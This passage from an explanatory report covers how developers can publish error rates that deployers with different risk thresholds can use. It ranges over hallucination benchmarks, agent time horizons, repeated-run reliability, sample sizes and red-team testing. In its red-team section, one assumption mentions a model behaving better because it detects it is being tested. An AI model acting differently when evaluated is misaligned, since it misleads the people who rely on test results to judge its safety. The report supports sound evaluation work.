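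The two curves can differ because the recorded confidence may not be what determines whether the model declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. They first had each model answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to decline. They measured its confidence both by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer and by the confidence it stated when asked separately. They then asked the same questions with the option to decline.

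Both measures helped to predict which questions a model would decline, and each added information that the other lacked, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity held information about confidence that neither measure captured. To test whether confidence affects the decision to decline, they altered this activity in Gemma. The model declined less often when they increased its confidence and more often when they reduced it.

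A curve built from one kind of confidence score can therefore be better or worse than the one the model produces by declining on its own. The instructions may also change the answers, for example by making them vaguer when errors are heavily penalized. Some models rarely use the option to decline. Kumaran and colleagues left a Llama model out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, even after a warning to avoid errors. Confidence scores could still produce a full curve for such a model.

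Developers should publish the first curve for deployers who receive a confidence score with each answer and apply their own cut-off, and the second for deployers who write a threshold into the instructions. They should label each point on the second curve with the threshold stated in the instructions, so that deployers can tell which instruction produces the error rate they want.

### How current models do when errors count

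AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known current benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0.

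A year later the best models do much better, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader on each of its three measures:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right minus wrong | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

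The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on the main measure, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

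These measures are enough to work out scores at other penalties. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its main score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. The table gives approximate scores per 100 questions.

| Risk threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | **68** |
| 25% | 57 | **61** |
| 50% | **54** | 46 |
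| 75% | **45** | 2 |
| 90% | **18** | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for deployers with thresholds below about 35%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for those with higher thresholds. A deployer with a threshold of 90% should not use Claude Fable 5.1 for such questions at all, at least if it behaves as it did in this test. Deployers who looked only at the main score would all have chosen Gemini.

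Sometimes the penalty for wrong answers doesn't affect which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. Astra gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it ranks higher at every threshold.

### Errors of different sizes and long answers

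A single penalty treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up a lift's weight limit, and that overstating the limit on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A developer can partly solve this by reporting the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately for different kinds of question, so that a deployer can apply a higher threshold to questions about doses than to questions about history. When two wrong answers to the same question differ in severity, the evaluator also has to grade how severe each error is, which requires a judgement about harm that deployers may not share.

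Long answers are even harder to score because they are often partly right. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, one of them false, and the threshold is 90%. If any false claim makes the whole answer wrong, the biography scores −9, the same as one with 20 false claims. If the evaluator scores each claim separately, it earns 19 − 9 = 10 points. Scoring by claim seems fairer, but a model could then raise its score by adding easy facts that nobody asked for. All-or-nothing scoring suits work that a single error would ruin. Artificial Analysis uses a version of it in a test of legal work, where a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication.

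A model's response can also express doubt without declining to answer. It can include a phrase such as "I would guess", leave out an uncertain detail, or contain a question about what the user meant. If the only categories are right, wrong and declined, the grader must put each of these responses in one of them, and the choice can change which model scores highest. An evaluator should therefore publish the grading rules along with the share of responses in each category. It should also check the grader, which is often another language model. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. Errors of this kind would reward bluffing, whatever the stated penalty for wrong answers.

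## Agents: reporting success at several levels of reliability

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Deployers often want to know how reliable an agent is on tasks of a given size. The success rate they need depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone would catch it.

### How reliable an agent has to be

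Suppose a deployer checks all of an agent's work. Checking takes a sixth as long as doing the task by hand, and it catches every failure. On a two-hour task, a success saves 100 minutes and a failure wastes the 20 minutes of checking. The risk threshold is 20/(20 + 100), so using the agent is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. Another deployer lets the agent work unattended. A success saves this deployer two hours, but an unnoticed failure takes 98 hours to fix, so the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time.

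The second figure is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because failures are serious and the results are hard to verify. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

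### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and the agent usually takes much less time.

The version of the test that METR used until mid-2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

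METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If a task takes a person time d, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/d)^β, so with a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Solving for d gives the horizon at any success rate:

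p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The table applies this formula to three hypothetical agents that all have a 50% time horizon of 120 minutes.

| Required success rate | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 29 hours | 10 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95% | 53 seconds | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 98% | 11 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 17 minutes |
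| 99% | 3 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 12 minutes |

If costs grow in proportion to task length, the deployer who checks everything could give tasks of up to ten hours to the agent with a slope of 1, while the deployer who checks nothing should stop at about two and a half minutes. The slope matters most to deployers who need high reliability. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, imply a slope of about 0.6, because its horizon was 12 hours at 50% reliability but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

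The ranking of two agents can also change as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists figures from METR's report on GPT-5. At a 50% success rate, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 shared the previous record of 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4, so Grok 4 must have been lower. On these figures, Grok 4 was better for deployers who could accept failure half the time, and o3 was better for those who needed 80% success.

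### Why the high-reliability figures are uncertain

The difference between Grok 4 and o3 may be noise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Intervals for comparisons between models are somewhat narrower, but METR still warns against reading much into a lead of 10% or 20%.

The reversal also depends on giving each agent its own slope. If all agents share one slope, the formula multiplies every agent's h by the same number, so the ranking is the same at every success rate. METR found that a shared slope better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures. Agents may still have different slopes, but about 230 tasks seem too few to measure the differences well.

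The same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement either. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Fitting other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2.

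Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logistic curve's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI systems, so a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way over that range. A deployer with 20-minute tasks would learn more from the success rate on tasks of about that length than from the horizon, and anyone can calculate that rate from METR's published raw data.

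METR does not report a 99% horizon, so the 1.2 minutes in the table above is an extrapolation, like any 99% figure calculated from METR's published horizons. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its whole suite contains, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. Few benchmarks have so few errors. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service simulation, researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks.

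The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is much more certain, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a deployer deciding which tasks to delegate needs the horizon itself.

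Deployers also have to check whether their work resembles the test. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In November it published results from newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human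 Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the slope is 1, the horizon would be 10 hours at 80% reliability and 24 minutes at 99%.

Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR had earlier found that even on software tasks, success dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A deployer whose work requires judgement should not rely on a horizon measured on tasks that a program can score.

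### Consistent and random failure

An agent with a success rate of 67% might always fail on the same third of tasks, or it might fail a third of the time on every task. The table compares these extremes, assuming runs are independent.

| Share of tasks | Always fails on a third of tasks | Fails at random a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successful on one run | 67% | 67% |
| Successful on at least one of three runs | 67% | 96% |
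| Successful on all three runs | 67% | 30% |
| Successful on all eight runs | 67% | 4% |

If the deployer can easily recognise a failure, for example because the new code fails its tests, random failure is better. The deployer can run the agent again and will have a working result for 96% of tasks within three attempts, whereas the consistent agent would fail on the same tasks each time.

If failures are hard to notice, consistent failure is usually better than random failure. A deployer that wants the same report every week can check the first few carefully and then either trust the agent or stop using it. If the agent fails at random, a few good reports are little evidence that the next one will be right. Consistent failure also lets a deployer give people the kinds of task the agent can't do, if it can identify those tasks in advance. If it can't, and every task is new, the two agents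 are equally risky. However, consistent failures may affect the same people each time, such as customers with an unusual type of booking.

Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, three attempts would raise the share of tasks it completed at least once from 50% to about 63%, far less than the 88% expected if every task were a coin toss.

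### Success on every one of several runs

Researchers call the chance of succeeding on at least one of k runs pass@k, and the chance of succeeding on all k runs pass^k. The first suits deployers who can pick out a good result, and the second suits those who need every run to work. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

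pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k).

The evaluator then averages this over all the tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but the estimate is very unreliable for a single task, and the errors even out only over many tasks. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. One more success would have given an estimate of 20%, and one fewer would have given 0%.

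A deployer cannot reliably calculate pass^k from the average success rate alone. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the success rate on a task to the power k is correct only if runs are independent. Even with independent runs, raising the average to the power k gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. In the GPT-5 example, cubing the 50% average gives a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row, but the correct figure is 37.5% because the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks.

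*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents 10 times on each of 500 tasks, criticises other papers for often basing their results on a single run. One run per task cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. A developer can fix this by publishing the number of runs and successes for each task, along with the time the task takes a human, if known. Deployers can then calculate pass@k or pass^k for the tasks that resemble their own. For a shorter summary, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those the agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none.

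*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows why results for different kinds of task should be reported separately. It gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in three tiers, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the 48 "go" tasks at least once but only 31% on all three attempts, so retrying would help a deployer who can spot a good answer. It solved none of the 18 "divert" tasks on any attempt, so more attempts probably wouldn't help there. GLM-5.3-Flash was also steadier on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5.

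### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of the 165 general-assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. The models came out over the 24 months up to mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably over this period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

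Part of their measure is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of

(2 × success rate on the task − 1)².

This measure equals 1 for a task when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that fails at everything therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. It also somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. For example, an agent that succeeds or fails by coin toss would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task. Even so, all the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

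Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but many did worse when they reworded the instructions. The models' stated confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA it did not get noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. A deployer who wants to check only the doubtful results needs confidence ratings that make this distinction. The study used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and it does not cover the GPT-6 models.

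Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does 1% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises against any combined score. It recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing, and doing more runs where mistakes are more serious.

Even a separate safety score includes a judgement about how serious different violations are. Rabanser and colleagues count a low-severity rule violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If, in 1,000 tasks, one agent commits ten low-severity violations and another commits a single high-severity one, such as exposing a customer's data, their totals are 2.5 and 1, so the second agent looks safer. A bank that considers the data leak 100 times as bad as a minor violation should prefer the first agent, but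 it can work this out only if the developer publishes the number of violations at each severity level.

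## How many test cases each threshold needs

Deployers with very high or very low risk thresholds rely on error rates that the developer measured from only a handful of errors, because a strict setting produces few false alarms and a loose setting produces few misses.

### Precision depends on the number of errors

If a system flags 10 of 1,000 negative cases, its measured false positive rate is 1%. Another 1,000 cases of the same kind could easily have produced 7 false positives, or 14. The relative standard error is the typical size of this chance variation as a share of the rate. For n negative cases it is

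√((1 − FPR) / (n × FPR)),

which is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of false positives. With 10 false positives it is about 32%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 false positives, and so about 10,000 negative cases.

The 95% confidence interval for 10 in 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. For the earlier hypothetical service that receives a million prompts, 990,000 of them safe, that means about 5,400 to 18,000 false alarms.

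At loose settings, misses are scarce. System B's loose setting, which suited deployer Y best, missed 5 of 100 positive cases. The 95% interval for that miss rate is 2% to 11%, so Y's cost of 280 could be anywhere from about 220 to 400, even if the false positive rate is exactly right.

Positive cases are often hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known violations are enough to measure a detection rate of about 85% to within 8.5 points. But if only 1% of transcripts contain a violation, finding 100 requires labeling about 10,000 transcripts. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) found that a usable ROC curve needs a minimum number of cases in each class, even if the total is large.

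The usual interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has a standard error of zero, so its interval is 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives the figures above:

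[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

### When a test finds no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without an error, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. The standard reference is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. Drug regulators also use it for side effects that no trial participant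 had.

| Error rate | Cases for a relative standard error of 10% | Error-free cases needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 29 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 29,956 |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 paper, in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical scans. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent, so the new one could still be much more dangerous.

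An upper limit is suitable for a cautious claim, but it can mislead a deployer who uses it to make a decision. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the false positive rate is zero, the baby certainly has it. If the rate is at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance is less than 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the data with expert opinion and estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes the chance 5.3%. A doctor with a risk threshold of 3% would act if using this estimate, but not if using the upper limit.

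### Intervals for one setting and bands for a whole curve

A 95% interval at one operating point is valid for a deployer who chose that point before seeing the results. A deployer who searches the whole curve for the best point is likely to pick one where chance made the system look better than it is. That deployer needs a confidence band, which should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time.

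Joining the 95% intervals for single points gives a band that contains the whole curve less than 95% of the time. If a curve had 20 independent points, all 20 intervals would contain the true values only 36% of the time. The real figure is higher because neighbouring points share most of their cases. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, therefore call joining the intervals a mistake.

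They compared three ways to draw a proper band and recommend one of fixed width:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original cases, allowing repeats, and plot its ROC curve.
2. Measure the largest distance between the new curve and the original one along a fixed diagonal direction.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the distance that 90% of the new curves stay within.
4. Shift the original curve by that distance towards the top left and the bottom right to get the edges of a 90% band.

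In simulations these bands contained the true curve close to 90% of the time, except with very small samples and in some tests of weak classifiers. A deployer who repeats the test on the same number of new cases should expect a larger difference, because the second curve also varies by chance. Macskassy and colleagues widen the band by a factor of √2 to allow for this.

Bands of constant width help little at strict settings. One method that has been tested allows an error of 1.36/√n in the false positive rate at every threshold, where n is the number of negative cases. With 1,000 negative cases, that is 4.3 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful to a deployer who needs a rate of 1%. A developer can serve such deployers better by naming a few operating points before the test and widening the interval at each. With five points, 99% intervals will all contain the true rates at least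 95% of the time, and they are only about a third wider than 95% intervals.

### Wrong labels set a floor

More cases do not help if some of the supposedly correct answers are wrong. Suppose that a share w of the cases labelled negative are actually positive, and that the system flags them as often as other positive cases. The measured false positive rate is then

(1 − w) × FPR + w × TPR.

If a fraction w of the cases labelled negative are actually positive, a perfect system would flag all of them and appear to have a false positive rate of w. If w is 0.5%, a system that finds 80% of positive cases and has an actual false positive rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of 0.5%, five times the actual rate.

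Errors on this scale are common. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. These errors matter more when a deployer needs to measure a low error rate. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate. Its best model is right 86.1% of the time, so the labels are accurate enough to measure improvements. But with 2.9% of labels wrong, the test could hardly confirm a false positive rate of 1%.

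Label errors can also hide a system's failures, because developers may blame the last few mistakes on the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed on some simple maths word problems (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025).

Rechecking labels matters most at strict settings, and it takes the least work there because there may be only ten false positives to review. But rechecking only those removes label errors that count against the system and keeps errors that favour it, such as positive cases that both the system and the label marked negative. Developers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the other cases.

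### Related cases count for less

The formulas above assume that test cases are independent. Test sets often contain groups of related cases, such as several questions about one text or many variants of one harmful prompt. A system that fails on one variant will probably fail on others, so each extra variant adds less information than an unrelated case would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on language model tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, and the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which repeats 250 maths questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

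A developer can estimate the loss in advance by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 290. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors that allow for groups are too small when a test has few cases, and recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

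Responses to the same prompt are also related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. The share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users, is unknown because the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

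### Choosing and testing a threshold on different cases

Setting a threshold so that exactly 1% of the test set's negative cases exceed it does not show that the false positive rate will be 1% in use, because the cases used to choose the threshold cannot also test it. For this reason, *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) treats a true positive rate read from the test curve at a chosen false positive rate as a description of past results, not as a setting ready for use.

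*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) shows how to choose thresholds properly for systems that look for manufacturing defects. Deng used 150 images of normal products to choose each threshold. To be at least 95% confident that the false positive rate would be at most 10%, Deng set the threshold so that only 8 of the 150 images (5.3%) scored above it. On separate images, the average false positive rates for the first dataset were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, one of the six thresholds exceeded the limit with a rate of 12.3%, which a 95% guarantee occasionally allows.

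With 150 normal images, the lowest rate this method can guarantee is 1.98%. Guaranteeing 1% takes 299 images, the same number as in the table above. The guarantee applies only while the normal products stay the same.

Deng's results also show that a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable operating point. Across three random splits of the data, one detector's AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the share of defects it found at the chosen threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

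### Whether net benefit needs a confidence interval

Net benefit is uncertain for the same reasons, but statisticians disagree about how this should affect decisions. Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that a deployer who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. In their hypothetical example, researchers test a model for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy on a sample of 600. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men, but its 95% interval just includes zero.

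A clinic that waited for a significant result would keep giving every man a biopsy, which is probably the worse option. It might also wait a long time, because a study with a reasonable chance of reaching significance would need four or five times as many men at a threshold of 10% and about 12,000 men at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few.

Kerr and two other statisticians had argued earlier that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, above all where the current policy is to treat nobody. The case for following the expected value is strong when the deployer has counted all the costs and can easily reverse its decision. It is weaker when a system is expensive to install and remove, or when a developer has tested many systems and published only the best result, which is usually inflated by luck.

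Uncertainty also matters when deciding whether to collect more data. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Vickers co-wrote, shows how to calculate what more data would be worth. Its example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 500 patients. At a risk threshold of 2%, the model's net benefit was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone aggressively, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0055.

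They then drew 10,000 new samples from the 500 patients and compared the options in each. The model was best in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone was best in the rest. For each sample they recorded how much a doctor who used the model would have gained by switching to the best option, which is zero if the model was already best. The average gain is the expected value of perfect information:

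average of max(0, NB of model, NB of treating all) − max(0, average NB of model, average NB of treating all).

The loss from uncertainty here was 0.0005 true positives per patient. With 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, eliminating that loss would be worth 400 more true positives, or 19,600 fewer unneeded treatments, per year. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that doctors should use the model for now and that a further study seems justified. A single hospital with 1,000 such patients a year loses at most half a true positive per year to the same uncertainty, so it has much less reason to pay for its own study.

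Because no real study removes all uncertainty, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) calculates the expected gain from a study of a given size.

### From a deployer's costs to the number of tests

Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, show how costs determine the amount of testing. Kaur compares two possibilities: the model is unsafe and causes harm in a share p of trials, or it is acceptable and causes harm half as often. If n trials produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

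[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is then the better choice if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. For someone who starts with even odds, the clean result has to divide the odds by L, which takes

n ≥ ln(L) / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]

trials. If L is 100, the risk threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

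| Harm of releasing an unsafe model (delay = 1) | Release if the chance that it is unsafe is below | Clean trials, harm rate 1% | Clean trials, harm rate 0.1% | Clean trials, harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 0.99% | **915** | **9,204** | **92,097** |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

The number of trials needed depends far more on how rare the harm is than on the exact cost ratio. A harm that is ten times as rare needs ten times as many trials, whereas treating an unsafe release as ten times as bad adds 457 trials to the first column.

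The number of trials also depends on how likely a deployer thinks the model is to be unsafe before testing. A deployer who starts at a 10% chance needs 478 clean trials instead of 915, and one who starts at odds of 1 to 100 needs none. Two deployers with the same costs can therefore reasonably require different amounts of testing.

Kaur credits the underlying mathematics to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's work on results with no events. Kaur's contribution is to show that, before testing, a developer can calculate which claims a test of a given size could support, instead of leaving this to expert judgement.

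Requiring zero failures is also very demanding. An acceptable model that causes harm in 0.5% of trials would complete 915 trials without a failure only about 1% of the time, so developers should plan for some failures. When testing against a harm rate of 1%, about 139 further trials can offset each failure, so 15 failures in 3,000 trials are about as reassuring as none in 915. An acceptable model would need about 3,000 trials on average to provide that much assurance.

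The numbers also depend on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent, so 915 variants of a few prompts are not enough.
- The test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to real user queries, although this comparison did not cover real attacks.
- The grader recognises harm when it occurs.
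- The model does not behave better because it has detected a test.

### What a clean result allows a developer to claim

If a model causes no harm in 520 independent trials, the size of AdvBench, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which would lower the limit to 0.14% if none caused harm. The developer should publish the limit with the number of trials and failures so that deployers can apply their own costs and starting odds.

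Even 2,100 prompts are too few for the most cautious deployers. A model that causes harm once in 10,000 trials would pass a test of 520 prompts 95% of the time and a test of 2,100 prompts 81% of the time. METR does not report a 99% time horizon for agents because it also has too few test cases.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures are enough for a deployer who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the same deployer would need 12 independent failures.

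A developer therefore has to report how often the method succeeds against both kinds of model. Measuring the first rate requires a reference model known to be capable of the harm, and the second rate is harder to estimate. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an attacker learns from each attempt.

Deployers can also ask for expert assessments, research on the model's internal workings, and studies of whether it helps people cause harm. Kaur notes that nobody has yet worked out how much these kinds of evidence should shift the odds. Until someone does, a developer can tell the most cautious deployers how low a harm rate it has demonstrated, but it can't tell them that the model is safe enough for them.

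## Applying published results to a deployer's own cases

A developer's error rates describe the cases in the developer's test. A deployer may see fewer positive cases, or positive cases that are harder to recognise, and the system may change after the test. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, propose a workflow for medical imaging that also suits most other classifiers. In a slightly adapted form, the deployer should:

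1. Estimate the local prevalence.
2. Convert the published results to that prevalence.
3. Choose a score threshold that fits its own costs and capacity.
4. Test the system at that threshold on local cases with known answers.
5. Monitor the results, and test again whenever the system or the cases change.

### Converting error rates to the local prevalence

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, follows from the two error rates and the prevalence:

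precision = TPR × prevalence / [TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)].

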